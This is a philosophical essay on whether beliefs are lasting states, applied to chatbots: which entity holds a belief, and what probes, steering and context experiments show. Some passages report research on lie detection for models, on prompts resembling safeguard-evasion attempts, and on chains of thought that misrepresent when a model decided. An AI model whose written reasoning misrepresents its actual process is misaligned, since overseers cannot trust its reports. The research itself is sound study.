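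Being put in a position to do something is different from gaining a new ability. A woman who flies from Toronto to London can now walk along Regent Street because she has an opportunity to use an ability she already had. Similarly, Hunter thinks that learning her uncle is ill gave Ruth a reason to phone the hospital but no new power, since she could already use a phone.

Hunter therefore rejects Ryle's view that belief is a disposition. Ryle said that someone who believes the ice is thin tends to skate warily, among other things. Hunter objects that wary skating exercises the skater's ability to skate. Her belief shows in the fact that she skates warily because, as she sees it, the ice is thin. This correction is useful because a nervous beginner may skate the same way on ice he believes is thick. It also fits the test results, since being in London is a state that has no phases and lasts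 through sleep, but is not an item inside the traveller.

The comparison still allows belief to have a causal role. If it rains on Regent Street, the traveller gets wet because she is there, so a position can help to explain what happens. The comparison also leaves open how to explain what people do when their beliefs are false. If the uncle is well after all, there is no illness for Ruth to respond to, yet she phones and her neighbour doesn't, so something about Ruth must account for the difference. Hunter does not try to explain rational positions in terms of muscles and neurons, but says that his account describes what such an explanation would have to cover. He thinks that people are natural, physical beings, so he can accept that Ruth's brain helps keep her in her position.

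### What defenders of inner items can say

Grammar cannot rule out inner items. Some philosophers hold that believing involves a sentence inscribed in the brain. In *Beliefs as Mental Sentences*, Stich explains that they offer this as the best hypothesis given a range of facts, including how we ordinarily talk, and not as a description of our ordinary concept of belief. Marcus notes that we speak of "much hate" and not of "three hates", just as we speak of "much water". But water consists of molecules, which we can count, and nobody could have discovered this from the grammar of "water". Marcus would answer that anyone who counts molecules has stopped counting water, which is true but doesn't show that water has no countable parts.

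Other defenders argue that states are particulars even without such a hypothesis. *Whither States?* (2020) argues that all of Davidson's reasons for believing in events are equally good reasons for believing in states. A leaf's turning red is an event and its remaining red is a state, and neither can be repeated. This suggests counting beliefs by who holds them, what they are about and how long they last without a break. If Ruth believes from Monday to Wednesday that her uncle is ill, then stops believing it and is persuaded again in June, she has been in two separate states.

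Marcus's arguments do not rule out counting states in this way. But states individuated like this are of little use to someone who wants to identify beliefs with brain states. Marcus points out that if the property helps determine which item we have, a different property means a different item. Ruth's having a certain belief would then be identical with her having a certain pattern of neural connections only if the two properties were the same, and Davidson's proposal was supposed to avoid that requirement.

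The hypothesis of inner sentences is more promising because it concerns items with physical properties of their own. If researchers altered only one structure in Ruth's brain, and this changed what she said about her uncle, what she inferred and whether she phoned the hospital, they would have good evidence for an inner item that helps to explain all three. Researchers can look for comparable structures in language models.

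Even then, the state of believing would not be an item. As Stich describes the hypothesis, belief is a relation between a person and a sentence in her brain. Ruth's owning an atlas is likewise a relation between her and a book, and the book is an item but the owning is not. So there could be sentences in Ruth's head, and events involving them could cause her to pick up the phone, while her believing that her uncle is ill remained a state she is in.

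## Applying the test to a language model

Ruth's belief about her uncle lasts while she sleeps. If a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, could have beliefs, something about it would have to last in a similar way. Philosophers have no agreed method for applying the temporal-shape test to these systems, so any classification of their parts is open to dispute.

### What lasts and what happens

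As *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) explains, a language model is a neural network that computes how probable each possible next token (a word or part of a word) is, given the text so far. Training fixes the network's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. To write a reply, the system runs the text through the network, selects a token, adds it to the text and repeats these steps.

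Each run through the network is called a forward pass, and the temporary values it produces are activations. The system usually caches some of these, known as keys and values, for reuse at later tokens. Some systems also save notes to a file that they can read in later sessions.

| Part | What obtains or happens | Temporal shape |
|---|---|---|
| Trained weights | The model has these weights until someone changes or deletes them | State |
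| Text in context | The conversation so far contains certain words | State |
| Stored keys and values | The cache holds values computed from the text | State, often a short one |
| Activations of one forward pass | One layer after another transforms the input | Extended event |
| Selection of a token | The system picks the next token | Momentary event |
| Generation of a chain of reasoning | Passes and selections follow one another | Process, or an extended event once complete |
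| Saved notes | A file contains certain sentences | State |

Weights and files are objects, so strictly speaking the state is that the model has those weights or that the file contains that sentence. A forward pass resembles working out a plan because it has a built-in end. If the power fails halfway through, the network has not computed the probabilities. Selecting a token resembles noticing a typo, since it takes a little time on a chip just as noticing takes a little time in the brain.

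A chain of reasoning needs more care, because writing it takes time and leaves a lasting text. In *State over Tokens*, Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) warn against treating that text as a record of the computation. They describe a program that calculates the sixth number in a series by appending one number at a time to a list: 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. The program needs the earlier numbers to reach 42, but the list does not show how it calculated any of them. Similarly, the words "I need to reconsider this approach" may stay in the context for an hour, but they do not establish that the model reconsidered anything.

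Levy and colleagues summarise the generation of text in a formula:

S(k+1) = S(k) ⊕ M(S(k))

S(k) is the text at step k, M(S(k)) is the token the model produces from it, and ⊕ means adding that token to the end of the text. They call the text a "state" in the computing sense, meaning whatever the next step needs. In their view, only the text carries information from one step to the next, because the system could recompute the stored values from it.

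Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, put more weight on the stored values. They calculate that in Llama 3 70B, a model much smaller than the leading ones, the prediction at token 101 draws on 64,000 separate links to earlier tokens, each carrying 128 numbers. These links can carry information that the text does not state. In one experiment they discuss, researchers asked Claude for a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Activity representing "rabbit" appeared at the line break, before Claude began the line "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

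The two accounts are compatible. The same text and weights yield almost exactly the same stored values, so the cache adds no information beyond them. But a reader who had only the text up to the line break could not find the planned rhyme in it.

### Eight hours without computation

Suppose a user and an assistant have a conversation of 1,000 tokens. At 10:00 the user sends a message saying that the meeting is on Tuesday, with "Tuesday" as token 400. The conversation reaches token 600 by 10:05, when the user leaves. For the next eight hours the system computes nothing for this conversation. At 18:05 the user comes back and asks which day the meeting is, and the assistant answers "Tuesday". The session ends at 18:15. From when to when did the assistant believe that the meeting was on Tuesday?

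The start of any belief about the day of the meeting is fairly easy to date. The values for each token are computed only from that token and earlier ones, so the values for tokens 1 to 399 cannot reflect the day, which is mentioned later. If the assistant formed the belief at all, it did so at about 10:00, when the system processed the message.

The pause corresponds to Ruth's dreamless sleep. The weights and the text last through it, but the stored values may not. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* offers developers a lifetime of five minutes, renewed with each use, or one of an hour. OpenAI offers a minimum of 30 minutes or 12 hours for its recent models, but only for prompts of at least 1,024 tokens. This conversation would be too short unless the developer's instructions made up the difference. At 18:05 the system will therefore probably have to process the earlier text again.

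Shanahan (2025) points out in *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* that one can pause a language model's computation between two tokens or two turns for any length of time without affecting the output. The user need not notice the pause. A brain, by contrast, stays active even during sleep.

A closer counterpart is O'Shaughnessy's person in suspended animation, whose mind has stopped but who still knows a simple sum. If that is possible, the assistant's inactivity does not show that it lost any belief at 10:05. At any time that day, it would have answered "Tuesday" if asked. It would have had to process the text first, just as Ruth would have had to wake up. Rebuilding the stored values does not show that the belief is new either, since a person's belief can also survive the replacement of its stored trace.

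An analogy from Levy and colleagues suggests the opposite answer. They imagine someone solving a problem on a whiteboard. Every ten seconds, her memory resets to what it was when she entered the room. In each interval she can read the board and add one word. If she reads on the board that the meeting is on Tuesday, she seems to learn this anew in each interval and to believe it for a few seconds.

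We can tell that she has forgotten it by questioning her just after a reset, before she looks at the board. Nobody can question the assistant at a comparable moment, because every question reaches the network together with the conversation. So if the believer is the network alone, the analogy holds, and the network has either a new belief at every step or no belief at all. If the believer includes the text, it never lacks the information.

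The length of the pause also depends on how time is measured. Measured in tokens, the supposed belief lasted from token 400 to token 1,000, and the pause took no time. But people ask about beliefs in ordinary time. If a colleague asked at noon whether the assistant had the right day, saying that noon fell between two tokens would not answer the question.

### Which believer?

The model itself is a poor candidate for having the belief, because its weights did not change when the user mentioned the meeting. At any time that day, it would have produced "Tuesday" or "Friday" depending on which the conversation said. It therefore acquired no belief about this meeting, although a later version might if the company used the conversation for training.

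The hardware is no better a candidate for what has the belief. As Beckmann and Butlin note, one machine can process several conversations at once, and successive parts of one conversation can run in different data centres. If another user on the same machine thought that the meeting was on Friday, the machine would have both beliefs.

They prefer what they call the virtual instance, which is the model as it runs on a single conversation, whichever machines run it. When another machine takes over, they allow two descriptions. Either a new instance begins by reconstructing the old one's history, or the same instance continues, its internal states "interrupted but not broken". On the first description, one instance believed in the morning that the meeting was on Tuesday, and another believed it in the evening. On the second, a single belief can last all day, because an interruption in the stored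 values need not interrupt the belief.

Some services also switch models during a conversation. The philosopher David Chalmers therefore proposes that the assistant is a thread, a sequence of instances that continue the conversation in turn. The Simons Foundation's *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, an abstract of one of his talks, attributes "quasi-beliefs" to such entities, a term that leaves open whether they have genuine minds. On this view, a single thread believed, or quasi-believed, all day that the meeting was on Tuesday, even if a different model answered in the evening.

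Beckmann and Butlin object that a new model cannot use the old one's stored values and has to compute its own. If the switch came after "His hunger", the new model might finish the line with "grew into a lifelong habit" instead of the planned "rabbit". They conclude that such a conversation contains two minds in succession. The new model would very probably still answer "Tuesday", because the text states the day but not the planned rhyme, so both minds would have the belief.

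In *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, Keeling and Street (2026) argue that the believer may be the character that the user and model sustain between them. They compare this character to the Dread Pirate Roberts in *The Princess Bride*, a role that several men take on in turn. In their view, the character plausibly has beliefs if attributing beliefs to it is the most efficient and accurate way to predict the conversation. The conversation records the character's history, so a change of model or machine need not end its beliefs.

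A character might instead exist only while the model is producing the character's words. Beckmann and Butlin ran a small experiment on Qwen 3 32B, using a conversation that gradually led it to describe itself as conscious. They measured how close its activations were to those typical of a helpful assistant. While the model processed the user's messages, this closeness hardly depended on which persona had been replying, so the persona was apparently not active during the user's turns.

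In a second experiment, the researchers edited the stored values for the model's earlier replies. When asked "who are you?" ten times, the unedited model called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time, and the edited model called itself a "language model" every time. These preliminary results suggest that a persona can return after a gap because later passes draw on values stored from earlier ones. Whether a persona's beliefs also have gaps depends on whether the persona must be active to hold them or only ready to return.

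The answers for the meeting are as follows.

| Believer | When it believed that the meeting was on Tuesday |
|---|---|
| The model | Never |
| A machine | While it held or was processing the conversation |
| The virtual instance | From 10:00 to 18:15, or one instance in the morning and another in the evening |
| The thread | From 10:00 to 18:15, even if the model changed |
| The character | From 10:00 to 18:15, or only while the model was producing its words |
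| An agent with saved notes | From 10:00 until it loses or corrects the note |

The answers that say the belief ends at 18:15 assume that the text is then gone. Shanahan observes that users can restart conversations they considered finished. If the text and weights kept the belief going for eight hours, they could presumably do so for a year in an archive. Anyone who finds that absurd needs to explain why the eight-hour pause was different.

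Saved notes raise a similar question. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) discuss software agents that live in a simulated town and record what they observe in a "memory stream". They suggest that the best candidates for an agent's beliefs are the sentences in its stream. Having a sentence stored there is a state that lasts overnight, but to count as a belief, the sentence has to be able to influence what the agent does. The program retrieves only memories that it rates as important and relevant. If it never retrieved "The meeting is on Tuesday", the sentence could stay on file for years without making the agent any more likely to attend.

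Shanahan thinks we do not have to choose one referent for a chatbot's "I", because the model fits better in some contexts and a single conversation in others. That is reasonable for everyday talk, but a statement about how long an assistant believed something is incomplete unless it specifies the model or the conversation.

The philosopher Jonathan Birch rejects all the lasting candidates. In a passage that Keeling and Street quote, he calls the persisting companion an illusion "because every step in your conversation is a separate processing event". But a state can last through a series of separate events, as when a liquid stays at one temperature while its molecules collide. So Birch also needs his further claim that a record of the conversation is too thin a connection between the steps. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the stored values provide a much richer connection, and Keeling and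 Street reply that the character was never inside a particular model.

### A single forward pass

One of the forward passes at 18:05 ends with the system selecting "Tuesday". Its activations last a fraction of a second, which seems too brief for a belief. Strictly, Steward's temporal holism excludes only beliefs that last no time at all. But she bases it on the link between beliefs and a person's capacities and history, and that link also makes it hard to accept a belief that comes and goes within one pass. Suppose engineers copied the system just before it answered, with no record of the conversation beyond that pass, and deleted the copy as soon as it had computed the same activations. Like Ana and Beth when they heard about the bridge, the original and the copy would match at that moment but differ in what they could go on to do.

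The activations could still be part of something like a judgement. The assistant's answer might reaffirm a belief it had held since 10:00, just as Ruth may have reaffirmed hers while in the shop. But the judgement may not coincide with the selection of the word, since the "rabbit" case shows that a model can settle on a word well before producing it.

Repeated computation can also sustain a state. Suppose the assistant writes 200 tokens explaining how to prepare for the meeting, and many of the passes draw on the stored values for "Tuesday". Each pass is an event and the writing is a process, but while it writes, the assistant is also in a state we might call having the day of the meeting in view. That state depends on the passes and ends when they stop. A belief that lasted until evening would have to depend on something else, such as the text together with the weights.

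### Chalmers on occurrent and dispositional attitudes

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) divides attitudes such as belief and desire into two kinds. Occurrent attitudes are active at a given time, and in a neural network the activations would encode them. Dispositional attitudes are usually inactive but can become active, and the weights would encode them. Chalmers has a dispositional belief that Paris is the capital of France even while he is asleep. If he actively judges that France has won more medals than Australia, that attitude is occurrent, and he thinks "judgment" may be a better name for it than "occurrent belief".

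This largely agrees with the temporal-shape test, which also distinguishes lasting beliefs from judgements. But the meeting example does not fit Chalmers's account of where a network encodes them. At noon the assistant's belief, if it had one, was inactive and therefore dispositional, but the weights contained nothing about the meeting. Chalmers offers his account only as a rough division, and we can repair it by allowing that text in context and saved notes can also encode dispositional attitudes.

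Chalmers hopes that researchers will build a "thought logging" system that lists an AI system's attitudes over time. In his example, a chess program has the goal of winning and judges, with a confidence of 0.8, that it will win if it moves its queen to f8. He recognises that a full log may be impossible. If a system believes that the meeting is on Tuesday, it arguably also has the dispositional belief that the meeting is on Tuesday or whales are fish, and the same goes for any other claim placed after the "or".

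One objection is that this definition yields far too many dispositional attitudes because it ignores how much computation it takes to make one active. The assistant can produce "Tuesday" almost immediately, but it might need a long calculation to say how many hours separate the meeting from the first Moon landing. It seems wrong to say that it believed the result all along. A limit on computation would exclude many such cases, but the limit would be somewhat arbitrary and might still admit the trivial "or" sentences.

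Belief is a state however many attitudes there are, but the number matters for a log, which needs separate entries. Chalmers suggests listing only occurrent attitudes, listing only the most significant ones, or searching for those that meet some criterion.

A log of occurrent attitudes would not show whether the assistant had believed the answer about the meeting all day or had worked it out afresh in the evening. Either way, the log would have the same entries, perhaps a judgement at 10:00 and another at 18:05, with nothing in between. Chalmers himself says that when a model's answers to a question vary with the wording, the model seems to make different judgements at different times without having a stable belief.

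### Bridges and thermostats

Classifying the assistant's supposed belief as a state specifies what kind of thing the belief would be, but does not show that the assistant has it. A bridge can be closed for a month, and a thermostat can be at the same setting all winter. Both conditions pass the tests for a state, but neither suggests that the bridge or the thermostat has a mind.

Chalmers says that even a thermostat plausibly represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has the goal of reaching 70. He calls these "generalized propositional attitudes", which do not require a mind. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss the worry that thermometers might count as believers if a system only had to be interpretable as having beliefs. One reply is that a system has beliefs only if attributing them explains its behaviour better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact does. A thermometer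 fails this requirement. But one of the simulated agents invited the whole town to a Valentine's Day party, and it is hard to explain that without mentioning its goal of holding one.

Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) argue in *Deflating Deflationism* that we may attribute beliefs to language models by default, as long as we use an undemanding sense of belief and are prepared to withdraw the attribution. They think that failures on related tasks can count against it, though a single failure may have another explanation. If the assistant answered "Tuesday" at 18:05 but then booked the meeting room for Monday, we would have a reason to doubt that it believed its answer. The wording of the attribution would not resolve that doubt, because "The assistant believes that the meeting is on Tuesday" is stative whether or not it is true.

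## Evidence that language models have lasting beliefs

If an assistant is asked at 10:01 and again at 18:05 which day a meeting is on, and answers "Tuesday" both times, it may have believed this all day, or it may have worked out the answer twice. Many experiments on belief in language models leave both possibilities open. They detect how a model responds to a sentence while processing it, and that response could be a judgement made at that moment or a sign of a lasting belief.

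### Four conditions for a belief-like representation

Herrmann and Levinstein (2025), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four conditions that something inside a model must meet to count as a belief-like representation. They look inside the model, where researchers have complete access to its activations, because the usual ways of measuring people's beliefs don't work on it. An economist can measure how confident someone is of rain by offering her a bet, but a language model cannot collect winnings and may not care about money.

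Researchers' main tool is a probe, a separate and usually simple classifier. They run true and false sentences through a language model, record its activations, and train the probe to tell from these alone which sentences were true. If the probe succeeds with new sentences, the activations carry information about truth, or about something correlated with truth.

The probe's classifications should mostly be accurate on subjects where we would expect the model to have true beliefs, since true beliefs are supposed to help explain why it performs well. They should also be accurate on more than one set of sentences. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell built probes that did well on sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France". When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60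 per cent, about what guessing would achieve.

A probe's verdicts on related sentences should be **coherent**. If it classifies "The cup is to the right of the dog" as true, it should also classify "The dog is to the left of the cup" as true. Researchers can test this without knowing the facts. For example, the number of stars in the Milky Way must be either even or odd, so a probe shouldn't classify both answers as true. But a probe could meet this condition by detecting popular opinion, because what most Westerners believe is fairly coherent too.

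**Uniformity** means that the same method should work for different subjects, such as cities and numbers. Activations are long lists of numbers, which we can treat as points in a space. In the simplest case, true sentences on every subject would lie further along one direction in that space than false ones. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that the direction can differ even between affirmative and negated sentences about cities.

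The model should use the representation to produce its output. To test this, researchers can ask a model whether "Paris is in France" is true, push its activations towards the false end of the truth direction, and see whether "False" becomes a more likely answer.

None of these conditions requires anything to last. When Ruth judged in the shop that her uncle was ill, her judgement could have been true and consistent with her other judgements. It could also have resembled her judgements on other subjects and led her to phone the hospital. It would then have met all four conditions even if it lasted only a moment.

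Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that their conditions concern beliefs at a single time. They leave open whether to add a condition about stability, partly because philosophers agree less about how beliefs should fit together over time, and partly because methods for measuring this are immature. Stability matters a great deal for classifying what the probe has found, though it may not matter for a lie detector, which only has to show what a model takes to be true when it answers.

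Repeated tests provide some indirect evidence of lasting beliefs. If a model's activations mark "Paris is in France" as true today and again next month, the model has a lasting tendency to respond this way, and a tendency is a state. But the repetition doesn't show that this state is a belief that Paris is in France. A pocket calculator shows 42 every time someone enters 6 × 7 because it has a lasting ability to multiply, not because it stores the answer.

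### What the probes find

*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a probe, built by Lennart Bürger and colleagues, that distinguishes clear truths from clear falsehoods with 94 per cent accuracy. It uses activations from layer 12 of a small model, Llama-3-8B, so the information is available in the early to middle part of a forward pass, before the model has computed its next token. This helps to show when an event happens during the pass, but it does not show that anything continues afterwards.

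Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested all four conditions. They applied probes to the residual stream, a running list of numbers that each layer adds to, and to single attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Large models were strongly sensitive to truth. Steering, or pushing the activations along the probe's direction, reliably changed the models' later behavior. Probes trained on varied data found directions consistent across subjects. Coherence was only moderate. The results were most encouraging for single heads. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that language models can have attitudes such as belief on some philosophical accounts, including minimal functionalism, which defines a belief by a fairly undemanding role.

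The moderate result for coherence is a problem for the claim that models have lasting beliefs, because if the verdict depends on how a sentence is worded, it is unclear which belief is supposed to last. The result for steering is better evidence, but it too concerns what happens during a run. If a surgeon changed Ruth's belief about her uncle, we would expect her to keep the new belief until she learned better. When researchers stop steering a model and start a new conversation, it answers as it did before the steering, because steering did not change its weights. Steering is therefore more like making Ruth misjudge a sentence than like changing her belief.

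Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, ask separately whether language models have internal representations of the world and whether they have stable dispositions to act. They conclude that models do have such representations, after comparing them with several philosophical theories of representation. These theories require, for example, that a representation carry information, affect behaviour, or share the structure of what it represents.

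One of their examples is Othello-GPT, a model that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, such as "F5 D6 C3", without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. Probes applied to its activations classified each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. If a corner stays black for twenty moves, a probe will very probably classify it as black after each of them. Something about the model may therefore last through twenty separate computations. But the list of moves determines the position at every stage, so the model might instead work out the corner's colour again each time, and the probe would succeed either way.

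Nearly every theory of belief requires dispositions to act as well as representations, but Goldstein and Levinstein find the evidence about dispositions inconclusive. They ask whether a chatbot's outputs are stable enough to be best explained by goals, and its behaviour in games suggests only that they may be. So the evidence is weaker for dispositions, which would have to last, than for activations, which they describe as temporary.

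### Changing a model's answer by changing its context

Other researchers study what models say and do. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models moral and political questions, such as whether governments should ban single-use plastics. They also gave the models related choices, such as whether to select single-use or reusable cutlery. The models then debated the question, faced attempts at persuasion, or simply read and did research. Afterwards the researchers repeated the questions and choices. They write a shift in stated belief as

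p(y | x, ∅) → p(y | x, c)

Here x is the question, y is the answer, c is the accumulated text and ∅ is an empty context. The models' stated beliefs shifted significantly, and their choices shifted too.

A change of this kind is not by itself evidence against lasting belief. People also change their minds after reading about plastics, and nobody concludes that they had no opinion before. The formula shows a more specific difficulty, which is that a new conversation starts with an empty context, so the original answers return. The model's general tendency has not changed, but the model in that one conversation has apparently acquired a new view. Whether a belief changed therefore depends on whether the believer is the model in general or the model in that conversation.

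*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) explains why lasting beliefs matter for detecting lies. Researchers often establish what a model believes in one context, then classify its answer in another context as a lie if it differs. This assumes that the model still holds the belief. Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model. Gemini kept identifying itself as Qwen, and they found it very difficult to get it to stop. Telling it to pretend to be Qwen did not have the same effect.

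Smith and colleagues compared this with role-play prompts from a test of honesty. In one, the model plays a secret service agent whom the President asks about a security breach. When they added "You can stop roleplaying now" and asked the model about itself, it almost always identified itself as Gemini again. They suggest that the Qwen instruction changed what the model believed, whereas the other prompts only gave it a part to play.

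Their comparison suggests a test: a role should end when the user says it is over, while a belief should end when there is evidence against it. Convincing evidence could make Gemini give up the claim to be Qwen, but so could prompts resembling those people use to get around a model's safeguards, which makes the case for belief less clear. Playing a role is also a state, since an actor can be in a role for two hours, so an answer that lasts through a conversation could come from either a belief or a role.

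### Following a fact through a conversation

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, tracked activations over many turns, mainly in Google's Gemma 3 27B. They wrote questions with yes-or-no answers and trained a probe to separate the true answers from the false ones. They then asked the questions at different points in a conversation and calculated a margin:

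margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)]

For each question q, φ is the probe's score for an answer, a⁺ is the true answer and a⁻ is the false one. Σ adds up the differences for all the questions. The margin is positive if the probe still favours the true answers overall and negative if it favours the false ones.

In a preliminary experiment, the user said it was "opposite day" and asked for the opposite of each real answer. After a few exchanges the margin became negative, even for basic science. The probe had probably been detecting the answer the situation called for, which is usually the true one. The researchers therefore trained a new probe on examples that included opposite day, so that it would pick out true answers whether or not it was opposite day.

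The researchers used it on two longer conversations, one about whether the model was conscious and one in which the model praised the spiritual power of chakras and finally described itself as a god. Gemma had not produced either conversation, but they presented both as though it had. The margin stayed positive throughout for general science questions but turned negative for questions about the conversation's topic. The table gives the model's accuracy on each set of questions.

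| Questions | Empty context | Opposite day | Consciousness conversation | Chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | – | 0% |

The general facts are the most promising candidates for lasting beliefs. A long conversation about something else hardly affected them, just as distraction does not interrupt a person's beliefs. The answers about chakras, by contrast, went from mostly right to entirely wrong. (The results for consciousness are harder to interpret, because it is disputed which answers are true.)

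Lampinen and colleagues think the reversals reflect role play more than changes of belief. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, one copy claimed that they were conscious and the other denied it. The activations went back and forth as the speaker changed. A belief that started and stopped with each speaking turn would be very strange, but a debater's commitment to her side does something like this. The activations also changed much less after science-fiction stories, which the conversation clearly presented as fiction.

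The reversals might instead mean that the model still distinguished true claims about chakras from false ones but encoded the difference in another way, so the probe misclassified them. The probe still classified the general questions correctly, so the encoding had not changed for every subject, though it might have changed for chakras. Anyone who uses one probe to follow a belief over time has to rule out such a change.

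The study covers few conversations, and asking a question may affect which role the model plays. The researchers also did not establish that the activations they measured caused the answers. The reversals were somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 than in the 27-billion one, and the 4-billion version changed little.

### When a model settles on an answer

Many models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, investigated how early in the reasoning one can predict the final answer. They gave multiple-choice questions to two large models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, and compared three methods at successive points:

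- A probe predicted the final answer from the activations so far.
- The researchers cut off the reasoning and made the model answer at once.
- Another language model read the text so far and reported which answer, if any, it indicated.

On MMLU-Redux, a broad set of questions that mainly require recall, the probe and the forced answers were accurate almost from the start, well before the text indicated an answer. On GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions, all three methods improved more gradually. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference between the probe's rate of improvement and the reader's was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, the figures were closer together, at 0.435 and 0.227.

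Two questions illustrate the difference. When DeepSeek-R1 was asked what "New World Order" meant, the probe predicted the answer with over 90 per cent confidence from the first step. The model still wrote that it needed to recall the term, and went through the four options three times. On a question about the programming language Python, the probe first predicted the answer that would have been right for Python 2. At step 38 the model wrote that the question concerned Python 3, and the probe's prediction changed as well.

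The Python case looks like a change of judgement at a particular time. In the other case, the judgement seems to have come before the model wrote any reasoning, and something then lasted while it wrote. This pattern appeared in 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 responses on MMLU-Redux, where the probe's confidence stayed at 90 per cent or higher throughout.

Predicting a model's answer does not show that the model has settled on it. A friend who knows Ruth's tastes may predict which restaurant she will choose before she has decided. Forced answers have a similar weakness, because a model made to answer early may guess. Boppana and colleagues got better evidence by stopping the model's reasoning once the probe's confidence reached 95 per cent. On MMLU-Redux, the model kept 97 per cent of its original performance and used 68 per cent fewer tokens. The rest of the reasoning therefore added little in most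 of these cases, which makes it more likely that the model reached its judgement early but does not show exactly when.

Simple probes that examined one token at a time performed close to chance, while the successful probe combined activations from many tokens. If something does last during the reasoning, then, it is apparently not present at every token. This suggests that the lasting condition belongs to the conversation's stored values as a whole, which fits Beckmann and Butlin's proposal that the believer is the virtual instance.

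The written text is also an unreliable guide to when a model changes its answer. Expressions of doubt, backtracking and sudden realisation were about half as common per step in responses where the probe was confident throughout, so they seem to reflect real uncertainty. For DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU-Redux, reconsiderations were twice as likely in the ten steps after a large shift in the probe's prediction as at other times. For GPT-OSS, however, such remarks tended to come before the shift. A remark like "Wait, I should reconsider" may therefore describe a change that has already happened or help cause one.

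### Behaviour and internal evidence

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that research on models should begin with their behaviour in varied circumstances. They repeat an analogy from neuroscience, that nobody would discover flight by studying an ostrich feather in isolation, so one first has to see what birds do.

Friedman and Duede are particularly concerned about acceptance, which the philosopher Michael Bratman distinguished from belief in 1992. A barrister may accept that her client is innocent, and plan her case accordingly, without believing it. What she accepts can be true, fit with other things she accepts, concern any subject and guide what she does, so it could meet all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions. But belief responds to evidence and stays much the same from one context to another, while acceptance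 depends on what is practically at stake. To tell them apart, we have to change the evidence and the stakes and see what the barrister does. Friedman and Duede doubt that probes trained on true and false sentences can reveal this difference.

The barrister example also shows a limit of the temporal-shape test. A barrister may accept her client's innocence without believing it, and she may do so for months, including while she sleeps, so acceptance is a state too. Even if an experiment proved that something in a model lasted, that would not prove the model believed anything.

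Friedman and Duede treat the conversation as a model's environment and suggest varying the model's instructions and training, the user's prompts, the tools available and how much earlier text the model can use. They also want what the philosopher Deborah Mayo calls severe tests, which a false hypothesis would almost certainly fail. They regard the experiment on plastics as a good example of their approach, and point out that we can state its results without assuming that models have beliefs.

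Researchers who look inside models can reply that the same behaviour may have different causes. In the "New World Order" case, anyone who read only the text would have thought the model was still deciding. A model keeping up a lie might also give consistent answers however an interviewer worded the question. Internal methods can help distinguish these causes. They also let researchers change a representation and observe the effect, which is better evidence of the representation's role than a correlation.

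This reply shows that behavioural evidence is not enough, but neither is internal evidence. Herrmann and Levinstein's condition of use requires a link with behaviour, and Friedman and Duede accept that internal methods may produce important results. For lasting belief, it makes sense to first establish that the same content guides what a model does at different times, and then examine the model's internals to see whether it stores that content, works it out again or is playing a role. On Steward's view, failing to find a single representation would not rule out a belief.

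### How to test for a lasting belief

A study of persistence would have to follow one piece of content through several kinds of change. The table applies this to the assistant that learned at 10:00 that the meeting was on Tuesday.

| What to change | Example | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Ask whether a dentist's appointment on Tuesday might clash with the meeting | Answers that agree about the day |
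| Topic | Discuss holiday plans for fifty turns, then return to the meeting | The same day as before |
| Time | Resume after eight hours | The same day as before |
| Session | Start a new conversation | The same day, if the weights or saved notes contain it |
| Role | Tell the assistant to stop any role play | The same day as before |
| Stakes | Make a mistake about the day very costly | More checking, perhaps, but no change of view without new evidence |
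| Reasons | Show it an email that moves the meeting to Thursday | A change to Thursday that lasts in its turn |

A model that fails the part of the test that varies the wording might pass after further training. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, used a training method intended to make beliefs vary less with context, and reduced the brittleness of a model's knowledge of less common facts by about 30 per cent.

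The pause is a much weaker test for an assistant than for a person, who could forget overnight. If an assistant passes after eight hours, that mainly shows that the company stored the conversation properly.

Asking in a new session is more informative. If a model says Paris is the capital of France in a thousand separate conversations, however users phrase the question, the tendency must come from its weights. The weights contain nothing about the meeting, so the assistant could give the right day in a new session only if it had saved a note or had some other access to the old text. If researchers deleted the note and the assistant could no longer give the day, any lasting belief would have belonged to the assistant together with its notes.

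The test also needs reasons, because a printed calendar can show the wrong day all year and nobody would say that it had a stubborn belief. Herrmann and Levinstein mention a standard rule for how confidence should change, called conditionalisation:

P₁(H) = P₀(H | E)

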